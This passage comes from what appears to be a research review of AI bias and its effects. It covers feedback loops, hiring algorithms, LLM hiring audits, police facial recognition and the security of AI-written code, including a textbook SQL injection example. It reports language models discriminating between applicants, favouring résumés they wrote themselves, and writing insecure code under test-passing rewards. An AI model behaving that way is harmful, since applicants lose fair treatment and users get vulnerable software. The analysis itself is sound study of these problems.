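Simulations show the increase. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), simulated police in Baltimore were spread fairly evenly across neighbourhoods on the first day and much less evenly about a year later. Ensign and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac, who combined Oakland's police records with public health data on drug use. PredPol's forecasts moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use and kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. In both studies, though, the researchers chose the rule for how patrols generate data. The results suggest that the loop is a serious risk for any department that feeds discovered incidents back into its forecasts, but they don't measure how large the effect has been in any real city.

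### Choosing some cases in order to learn

The lender in the first example could discover its mistake by occasionally lending in the town it now avoids. Computer scientists call this exploration, which means sometimes choosing a case because the outcome is uncertain. An officer who chose each day's area by tossing a fair coin would always be exploring and would learn the true crime rates without any correction.

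Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a more economical version on 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in business and data analysis. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained a model on people who got interviews in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. An ordinary version then selected those with the highest predicted chance. The exploring version gave each applicant this score:

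$$\text{score}=\text{predicted chance}+1.96\times\text{uncertainty}$$

The uncertainty is larger for people whose education, work history or demographics are unusual in the training data. For example, an applicant with a predicted chance of 20% and an uncertainty of 2 points scores about 24%, while one with a predicted chance of 15% and an uncertainty of 8 points scores about 31% and gets the interview. Both versions processed the applications from 2018 and early 2019 in batches of 100 and retrained after each batch.

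| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The ordinary model selected better candidates than the recruiters by the company's standard, but cut this group's share of interviews by more than half. The exploring model lost a little of this gain in quality, but the group's share of its selections was nearly twice its share of applicants. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs, the group's share of selections fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. When they gave the ordinary model a quota that matched the applicant pool, only about 10% of its choices would have been hired.

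The last row of the table is an estimate, because many of the applicants the models chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred their chances of being hired from interviewed people with similar résumés. This would mislead if recruiters had been rejecting people for good reasons that the data don't show. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those let through by strict recruiters did no better than those let through by lenient ones, so recruiters don't seem to have known much that was missing from the data. The measure of quality is a greater worry, because managers decide who gets hired, and any prejudice in their interviews makes an applicant look weaker. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for too few employees to settle this question.

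The study is good evidence that a hiring model need not trade diversity against quality, but weaker evidence that exploration breaks a feedback loop. The models never ran in the company, so they could learn only from applicants whom a recruiter had also chosen to interview, and neither version visibly learned over the 16 months. Li and colleagues could demonstrate learning only in simulations. When they made Black applicants steadily more likely to succeed, the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the ordinary one, which rarely selected a Black applicant and so had little data to learn from. In simulations where minority applicants became weaker, the exploring model selected far fewer of them, so the bonus does not guarantee anyone a place.

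Exploration also puts some of the burden of learning on other people. An unsuccessful interview wastes an afternoon, but a failed loan can ruin a borrower's credit, so a lender would need to explore more carefully than an employer.

### Models that learn from other models' output

Generated text and images can create a similar loop. People post a model's output online, and a developer later collects it as training data for the next model. Here a model supplies data that used to come from people, whereas the lender's records were missing.

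Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, set a limit on how far this can go. Suppose that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, and that training adds at most δ to whatever bias the data contain. If the model's bias eventually settles at b above the human level, only the model-labelled examples carry the excess, so the data are $\frac{k}{m+k}b$ above the human level. Training then adds up to δ more. In the worst case,

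$$b=\frac{k}{m+k}\,b+\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad b=\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If a model labels four out of every five new examples, the total bias can be at most five times what one round of training adds. The bias therefore stays bounded as long as people keep supplying fresh examples and the models don't influence those people. If the share of examples that people supply shrinks towards zero, the limit grows without bound.

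In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, bias sometimes grew, sometimes stayed stable and sometimes declined. One experiment used a collection of small images, half of which showed dogs. The model labelled 80% of the images added in each round, but after 90 rounds the share it labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy had improved as the data grew. Bias grew more in the photographs of activities that Zhao and colleagues had studied. In activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% of the people as women, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. Of that 27-point rise, 20 points came from ordinary amplification, before the loop had begun. In activities with mostly men, the share labelled as men also rose.

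In another experiment, a small language model completed sentences. When it drew its words at random according to their probabilities, 14.5% of completions were toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely completion, the share fell to 11.5%, because always choosing the most likely answer makes rare answers rarer. Toxicity isn't a gap between groups, but the same effect turned 60% women into 100% in the cooking example.

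A rare group can therefore vanish. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators and classifiers in which each model learned at least partly from its predecessor's output. In one experiment with photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared. They found that unfairness could develop even when the original data were unbiased, and that choosing each training batch so that every group was represented reduced it.

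### Do language models get more biased with each generation?

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran five rounds of this loop with a small language model and 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions. In each round, the model wrote new biographies and then trained on them. It either continued the opening of a real biography or wrote a whole one after seeing three real examples. In some runs the same model kept training from round to round, and in others each round started from a fresh copy. Proskurina and colleagues then checked how often the model recognised the profession in real biographies of men and of women. Their gap score averages the squared differences between these two rates across professions, so zero means equal recognition in every profession.

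| Round | Same model, real openings | Same model, whole biographies | Fresh copy, real openings | Fresh copy, whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap widened in the first round in all four settings and was still above its starting value after five rounds. But it didn't grow steadily, and in the second column it fell almost back to its starting value. That fall is hardly a recovery, because the model was failing by then, and a model that gets worse at everything can look fairer. Its score on a general-knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and it recognised fewer professions.

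Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of decline appear. The first round supports this, because the gap rose while general knowledge barely moved. The later rounds support it less well, because the gap and general knowledge usually worsened together. Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. In the setting with the widest final gap, one benchmark score for gender bias doubled, while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences in another test ended slightly below where it began. The model was very small by current standards, and filtering the generated text might change the results.

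In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) make a much broader claim, that biases "compound across generations" of language models. They argue that people who work with a biased model pick up its bias and make biased decisions, which then enter the text and feedback that train the next model. Their paper is a commentary with no experiment of its own, but it cites studies in which newer models often show more bias than older ones, particularly in indirect tests, such as judging a speaker by dialect when the prompt never mentions race.

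Those comparisons may show that some biases are increasing, but they don't show that a loop is the cause. Newer models also tend to be larger, and they differ from older ones in their data and training methods. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that hidden biases grow as models scale, which would produce the same trend without a loop. They also report that training on human preferences has reduced open bias, so the trend differs between kinds of bias. The experiments above make compounding plausible where a model's output displaces human data, but much less plausible where fresh human data keep arriving and the model samples its answers in proportion. Nobody outside the developers knows which case better describes how current commercial models are trained. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to keep their old models, disclose their data sources and give researchers access to versions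 saved at successive stages of training. This would make it possible to separate a loop from the other causes.

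## How biased are AI systems in use, and are they worse than the people they replace?

The best evidence comes from hiring, and it is mixed. In records from one large vendor, about one position in ten had a substantially lower recommendation rate for Black applicants, although the vendor's overall figures looked fine. The records don't show what human recruiters would have decided about the same people. The few studies that compare the two suggest that an algorithm can be fairer or less fair than recruiters, depending largely on what its developer trained it to look for. The use of language models in hiring is newer, and most of what researchers know about it comes from fictional applicants.

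### Passing overall, failing job by job

Bommasani and colleagues analysed pymetrics records of 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published selection rates for all its applicants together and found no gap that would prompt an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a racial gap in each one, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job.

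| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 20% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant (z is 2.83 for the warehouse job and 3.09 for the finance job). The pooled figures are exactly equal because the two gaps cancel out, but a Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing from the model's preference for Black warehouse workers. US guidelines assess each job separately.

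The real data were less symmetrical than this example. After the correction for repeated testing, 82 positions (10.62%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and only 4 of 877 showed it on white applicants. Pooling the positions diluted these large gaps by averaging them with many small ones.

Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, 25.87% of their total, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The share of applications is higher than the share of positions partly because a gap is easier to confirm statistically in a position with many applicants. Adverse impact on Asian applicants appeared in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of Asian people's applications. Gender gaps were much smaller, with adverse impact on women in 1.75% of positions.

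The gaps were large where they occurred. The models would have had to recommend another 11,513 Black applications, or 29 more out of every 100, to match the most-recommended group in each of the 82 positions.

Luck can't explain much of the adverse impact on Black applicants found in 82 positions. Some could arise by luck, because the test compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and the best group's result is partly luck. Even white applicants had an average ratio of 0.96 on this test. But luck should affect Hispanic applicants about as often as Black applicants, since the two groups were of similar size, and only 6 of 748 positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants. The true number for Black applicants may well be higher than 82, because about 60% of all applicants did not state their race.

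The models never received an applicant's name, race or gender, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before release. In *Q&A*, an interview with the researchers (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games was a proxy for race. One game has players pop balloons to measure their appetite for risk, and Bana notes that risk may look different to someone living in poverty. The models also learned from each client's current employees, who may not have been diverse. Bana stresses that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

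It also does not measure how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, and it can't determine whether a less discriminatory model was available. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer, but it does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

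Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, goes beyond the data when it says that such tools "increase racial bias". Showing an increase requires a figure for what would have happened without the tools, and the records don't contain one. The nearest figure for human hiring comes from Kline, Rose and Walters, economists who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. They found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of the positions. That figure and the 10.62% measure different things. The economists kept qualifications equal and varied the name, so their figure isolates the reaction to race. The pymetrics gaps may also include real differences between groups in whatever the games measured, whether or not those differences matter for the job.

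### The same people, rejected again

When one employer rejects an applicant, another may judge them differently, but this is less likely if both employers use the same vendor. The vendor kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for any new application, so applicants did not take a new test. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, which gave an applicant the same score at each.

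Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. Bommasani and colleagues compared these figures with what independent decisions would produce. As a rough version of their calculation, suppose every position rejects 42% of its applicants, the average across all applications. The chance of being rejected from all four would be 0.42⁴, or about 3%, and from all ten about one in 6,000. The researchers used each position's own rejection rate instead, and total rejection was still more common than independence predicts for every number of applications. The 4% figure is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere, while the 10% figure is based on 35,712 people.

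Independence is a demanding standard, however, because a weak applicant will tend to be rejected by many employers even if each one judges separately and well. People also stop applying once they find a job, so those who keep getting rejected are probably overrepresented among people who reach ten applications.

Bommasani and colleagues answer that total rejection in the experiment by Kline and colleagues was about as common as independent decisions would predict. This supports their case less than it seems to, because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make separate employers agree about real people. The experiment also shows that total rejection can be common without exceeding what independent decisions would produce. Of the invented applicants with four applications, 29% heard from nobody,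 because employers called back only about a quarter of the time.

A simulation gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't depend on who keeps applying. The researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run them through 495 models. This produced usable results for 939 applicants, each of whom passed at least 52 models. They then gave each applicant a random selection of models from positions that similar people had applied to. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In the real records, 84% of people had applied through pymetrics only once.

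### Does sharing an algorithm leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), two researchers at MIT, argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing a hiring algorithm changes who misses out on a job but not how many people do. They imagine 100 people competing for 90 jobs. Ten will go without, whether the employers share one ranking or each use their own. Under a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate, and the runner-up becomes the next employer's first choice. With separate rankings, a person can come second on every list and still not get a job.

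They also ask whether sharing one algorithm makes it more likely that a whole social group misses out, and find that this depends on the algorithms available. If every algorithm puts some group or other at the very bottom, a shared one is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm does this, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but an unlucky mixture could. Bias is also easier to find and correct in a shared algorithm.

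The argument is convincing about the number of jobs but less so about screening. The pymetrics models applied a fixed cut-off rather than filling a fixed number of places from a ranking, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people get past fixed cut-offs when the algorithms differ. They reply that getting past a screen does little for an applicant unless it leads to a job, and the number of jobs hasn't changed.

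Even if the number of jobless people stays constant, the same people could be jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan respond that any decent algorithm will change its ranking as people gain skills and experience, and they call one that looks only at fixed traits a caricature. But pymetrics came fairly close to that for almost a year at a time, because an applicant who learned new skills in month two still had the old game results in month ten.

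They take two other objections more seriously. The first is that employers who judge separately have more information between them, because their mistakes partly cancel. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers with separate estimates hired better people than employers who shared a single estimate. Employers who shared the average of all the estimates did best, though it is unclear whether rival companies would ever pool their judgements. The second objection, which they find perhaps the most compelling, is that employers who share an algorithm may never try the candidates whose estimates are uncertain. This is the problem of the lender who stops lending in one town, but with every lender stopping at once.

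### A racial gap that changed direction

Employers increasingly have large language models read applications. Few researchers have been able to see the results in real companies, so others test the models the way economists have long tested employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created pairs of invented applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender. One applicant had a name common among Black Americans and the other had one common among white Americans. Each of 14 models read a real job posting and one applicant's profile, then answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Every model judged 24,024 pairs.

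GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, usually gave both applicants in a pair the same answer. It treated them differently in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, choosing only the white applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443. That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear preference. (Two of the nine results are weak enough to disappear after correction for testing 14 models.)

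| Who or what decided | Gap in favour of white names, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago, study published in 2004 | 3.2 |
| 108 large US employers, 2019–2021 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, May 2023 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, November 2024 | −0.16 (no clear gap) |
| GPT-5.4 mini, March 2026 | −0.14 (no clear gap) |

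Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected when they trained models to behave well, then moved closer to neutral as their methods improved. That fits the OpenAI models in the table, but the audit did not test this explanation. The evidence for the reversal also comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one from 2023. The finding that recent models don't prefer white names in this kind of test is better supported, because it holds for models from eight developers.

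The gaps are usually small by the four-fifths rule, whichever group they favor. If a model passes 50% of one group and 47% of the other, the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. But the same 3-point gap would fail the rule if the rates were 10% and 7%, because the ratio would be 0.7. The importance of a gap therefore depends on how selective the employer is. Gao and colleagues consider a consistent preference for either group unfair.

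A test that varies only the name also misses most of the ways a model can treat groups differently. The pymetrics models were given no names and still produced gaps of about 29 points in the worst positions. A language model could ignore names but favour certain universities, hobbies or unbroken careers, all of which can act as proxies for group membership. A good result on invented pairs is therefore not enough, and an employer also needs to check the selection rates of its real applicants.

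### Women preferred, but at lower pay

Gao and colleagues ran the same test for gender on 13 of the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, and two did not clearly favour either gender. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women most strongly, by 5.80 points.

Other tests also find that recent models tend to prefer women, but they cast some doubt on whether the bias simply reversed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women. It also describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries tested, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. Different versions of GPT-3.5, different prompts or different résumés may explain the conflict. The paper cites evidence that small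 changes in a prompt can reverse a bias.

One experiment tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, using twelve pairs of male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale, and the preference was significant in four of the five models. Models that copied Japanese workplaces would presumably favour men, since very few managers in Japan are women. Telling the models to disregard gender barely reduced the gap. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of it, but GPT-4o then refused to assess 42% of the applications because the redacted text triggered its safety filter.

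A model can favour women in hiring and still propose lower pay for them. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models three questions about the same résumé: how qualified the person was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Women were 14.46% more likely to get a "yes" on hiring, and most models also rated them as more qualified, but most proposed paying them less. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, and the widest, from one model in one industry, was 11 cents. Gerszberg and colleagues put the actual US gap at 16 cents. The models tested were from an earlier generation that included Llama 2 and GPT-4. The results still show why testing one decision is not enough, since an employer who looked only at hiring would have concluded that the models favoured women throughout.

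### Applications written by AI

Applicants also use language models, which has created a new kind of unequal treatment. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, keeping the information the same. When a model compared the two versions, it usually chose its own. By the study's measure, this self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% across the main models, even after adjusting for differences in writing quality.

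The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The disadvantage was largest in fields such as accounting and sales. Two simple changes reduced the preference by 17% to 63%: telling the model to ignore who or what had written the résumé, and taking a vote that included smaller models, which are worse at recognising their own writing.

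The effect looks smaller when every applicant uses AI. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them out of ten. When the scoring models were given only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average and the least favoured lost 0.53. When they were also given the candidate's CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, well-suited candidates scored 2.25 points more than moderately suited ones on their CVs alone. In the worst pairing of writing models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letter.

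The choice of a writing tool doesn't define a social group, so this isn't bias in the sense used here, but the choice could become a proxy for one. The scoring models consistently gave lower scores to letters written by small models that run free on a laptop, and applicants who can't pay for a better model may be poorer than the others. Human employers aren't neutral about AI-assisted writing either. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and led to more hiring.

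### Algorithms compared with recruiters

Only a few studies have compared an algorithm with human recruiters on real applicants. In the study by Li, Raymond and Bergman described earlier, the developer's choice of what to reward mattered more than whether a person or a model chose whom to interview. Two models learned from the same company's records. One picked the applicants most likely to be hired, and would have more than halved Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews. The other also favored applicants whose prospects were less certain, and would have more than doubled that share.

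*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) summarises other favourable evidence. Cowgill found that a machine-learning résumé screener selected better candidates than human reviewers did and gave more interviews to people with unconventional backgrounds. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overrode an algorithm's test scores hired people who left sooner. In an older study, Autor and Scarborough found no evidence that standardised tests harmed minority applicants. All three studies predate today's language models, but they concern real hiring, so they are stronger evidence on this question than studies that use invented résumés.

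Aka and colleagues tested a newer approach, in which an AI system interviews every applicant for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report for the recruiter. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. Some recruiters chose a shortlist after seeing the reports, and others after seeing only résumés and an automated résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which shortlist each came from. The manager passed 46% of the candidates chosen by recruiters who had seen the reports, compared with 29% of the others. The size of the difference is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 34 points.

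Their second experiment put the AI interview into a normal hiring process with 34,493 applicants. The AI interview did better by 20 points, but the interval includes zero. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, which built the system. The results concern how well recruiters choose, and the headline comparison doesn't break down success by race or gender.

About 75% of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it. Gender, education and résumé quality explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, which is reassuring about bias here. But Aka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Avery and colleagues with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which a recorded interview scored by AI cut the share who continued by 53%. Women and the best-qualified applicants were especially likely to leave. Selection rates calculated only from people who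 finish the assessment would not show this loss.

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that algorithms are either worse or better than recruiters. Vendors have often claimed they are better, and Lichtenberg notes that pymetrics long marketed its games as more objective than résumé screening. An employer could test this for its own hiring. In the interview with Smith, Bana recommends letting a random subset of applicants past the algorithm and seeing how they fare. If some of those it would have rejected do well, the employer has direct evidence of the algorithm's mistakes and can sort those mistakes by group. Recruiters may also follow a biased recommendation, and the combination can then be worse than either alone.

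### Police facial recognition

Error rates differed much more between groups in software used by British police. In December 2025, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published tests of the software that police use to search a national database of custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, measured how often the software suggested a match for a person who wasn't in the database. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

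The rates depend on how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. A stricter setting reduces false matches for everyone but makes the software miss more of the people police are looking for. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests. The published rates don't show whether officers searching the same photographs by eye would make fewer mistakes or spread them more evenly.

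## Does software written by AI contain more security flaws?

It is unclear whether AI-written code has more security flaws than human-written code, because few studies compare the two on the same task. AI models often write code that works but is insecure. Newer models do this less often on short exercises, but in a 2026 test of six leading models on harder tasks from real projects, the best model produced code that was both working and secure only a quarter of the time.

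### Why a model writes insecure code

The customer look-up described earlier is a well-known case. Here are an unsafe and a safe way to write its database query in Python:

```python
# Unsafe: the visitor's text becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Safe: the visitor's text stays separate from the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
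```

If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the unsafe version selects every customer whose name is empty or for whom 1 equals 1. Because 1 always equals 1, the visitor gets the whole table. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the query. In the safe version, the database treats whatever replaces the question mark only as a name, so it finds no match. Both versions pass a test that uses only ordinary names.

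Models write unsafe code partly because they learn from public code, which contains a lot of it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls this the central weakness of coding assistants. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents rewrite parts of real projects whose original code contained a known flaw. Security experts examined 20 failures from each agent and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original code from memory, including the flaw.

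Developers also train coding models by rewarding them for passing tests, most of which check only whether the code works. Wu and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the problem, although they didn't test the idea.

Requests for code seldom mention security. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by 16 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1. In *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), which tested five older models, a reminder reduced the share of flawed programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. So the missing instruction is part of the cause, but how much it matters varies by model.

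AI-written code can be more secure when the programming library it uses enforces a check that the prompt leaves out. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code that checks the digital signature on a token, a piece of text that a program uses to confirm where data came from. Of the solutions that worked, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The Python library can't read a token unless the code specifies which signature method to accept, so nearly every Python solution specified one. The insecure Go solutions accepted methods they should have rejected.

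### What controlled tests have found

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on 89 programming scenarios and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the resulting programs. They drew the scenarios from a list of the most dangerous types of weakness, so the figure applies to code where mistakes were easy to make. A later analysis of 331,000 C programs from nine models, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites, found that at least 62% were vulnerable, with little difference between the models.

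Whether newer models write more secure code depends on the test. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites an industry test in which 45% of samples failed and newer, larger models showed no improvement. Santos de Moura and colleagues give a better answer because they followed seven model families through three generations. Each of 32 models made 100 attempts at 119 short functions, with no instructions about security. One test checked whether the function worked, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular flaw.

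Every model family improved. The share of attempts that produced working code but failed the attack test fell from about 30% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5, released between the two, did slightly better at about 10%. For Google's flagship, the share fell only from 31% to 28%. But the newer Google model wrote working code in 94% of attempts, up from 69%, so more of its attempts could count as working but insecure. Among the programs that worked, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30%.

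Some flaws persisted in the code from nearly every model. For example, a program that logs a visitor's message should remove line breaks so that the visitor can't forge extra log entries, but almost no model's code did this. Newer models also introduced mistakes that older ones had avoided. Older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote plain text searches, but the newest wrote code that treated the visitor's search text as a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). A carefully chosen pattern can keep a computer busy for a very long time.

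*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) also found that, across 13 models, those that solved more hard programming problems wrote code with fewer security issues per thousand lines. But on larger tasks taken from real projects, the leading models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points lower on security tests than on functional tests.

Wu and colleagues set even harder tasks, turning each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three: writing a function, writing a file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The agents got a description of what the software had to do, with no mention of security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and replayed the known attack. The six agents produced working code in 74% to 91% of tasks, but working and secure code in only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it secured all three versions of the task for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

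The agents did best on memory errors, where a third of their attempts both worked and were secure. They succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts when the software had to withhold certain information from users, and in 2.4% when it had to refuse to contact certain network addresses. A careful programmer checks memory limits by habit, but deciding which information to withhold requires knowing what the owner wants to keep private, which wasn't in the description.

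These results don't show that people would do better, because nobody gave human programmers the same descriptions. Wu and colleagues also chose only cases in which the original project had contained the flaw, so the original developers had failed every one.

Blain and Noiseux used a stricter definition of a flaw. They had seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, write 3,500 programs for security-sensitive tasks, and flagged 55.8% of the programs using a tool from the company they founded. For 1,055 of its findings, the tool also used a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints to find an input that would trigger the fault.

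In a typical case, a C program reserves memory for n four-byte numbers without checking the size of n. If n is 1,073,741,825, the program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes. That is too large for 32-bit arithmetic, which wraps round to 4, so the program reserves four bytes and then writes more than a billion numbers into memory that belongs to something else. But on most current computers, C does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, and the same input wouldn't wrap. Some of the "proven" flaws may therefore be harmless in practice, though the researchers triggered real faults in six of the seven cases they tried to exploit.

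### AI-written code in real projects

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied code in real use. They built a detector that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a file. They ran it on files changed between 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts public code, and on more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly reported vulnerabilities.

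People introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities counted. The AI-written flaws were about as severe as the human ones, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10, a difference that was not statistically significant. Attackers could exploit 86.8% of the AI-written flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones. AI code was overrepresented in certain types of flaw, accounting for about half of one type involving improperly escaped output and 43% of cases of weak password protection.

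The detector attributed between 25% and 45% of files to AI, depending on the programming language, but less than 25% of the vulnerabilities. This difference doesn't establish that AI writes safer code, because the two shares come from different collections of code and people use AI more for some tasks than others. The detector found AI use most often in documentation, which rarely contains a vulnerability.

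The larger problem is the detector, which was right only 72% of the time on a test set that was half human and half AI. Its published scores imply that it labels about 29% of human-written files as AI. If that error rate held in real projects, the detector would report 29% AI code in a project where nobody had used AI, more than it reported for Java (25%) or C (27%). It also attributed 60% to 68% of contributions in 2022 to AI, although ChatGPT was not released until late that year. Mislabelled files blur any difference between the two kinds of code, so the similar severity scores are weak evidence that AI code is as safe as human code. The differences in flaw type may also partly reflect which kinds of code the detector tends to label as AI.

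Wang and colleagues report that near-identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects, which they attribute to shared models rather than shared programmers. They describe this as a general pattern but don't say how often it occurs. Controlled tests support their explanation. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that models from different companies wrote unfiltered messages into logs in the same way. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had three chatbots write three small office scripts each, and nine of the 17 kinds of flaw appeared in code from all three chatbots. That study is weak evidence because it relied on an AI reviewer to identify the flaws. The reviewer was told to list at most five per script and listed exactly five every time.

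If programs shared templates, an attacker who learned to exploit one program could use the same method on many others. The flaws would also be easier to find, since one scanning rule could detect every copy.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, identified AI-written code without a detector by searching GitHub for comments such as "by ChatGPT". They collected 7,703 files in February 2024, over 90% of them credited to ChatGPT. Of the 7,117 they could analyse, 861 (12.1%) contained at least one flaw that the scanner CodeQL detected. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python and about 9% for JavaScript. Some of the flawed code may have been written by people, because the researchers counted everything after the comment as AI-written and the first flaw typically appeared 43 lines later. People who credit ChatGPT may also be less experienced than most programmers,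 and the study had no comparison group of human-written files.

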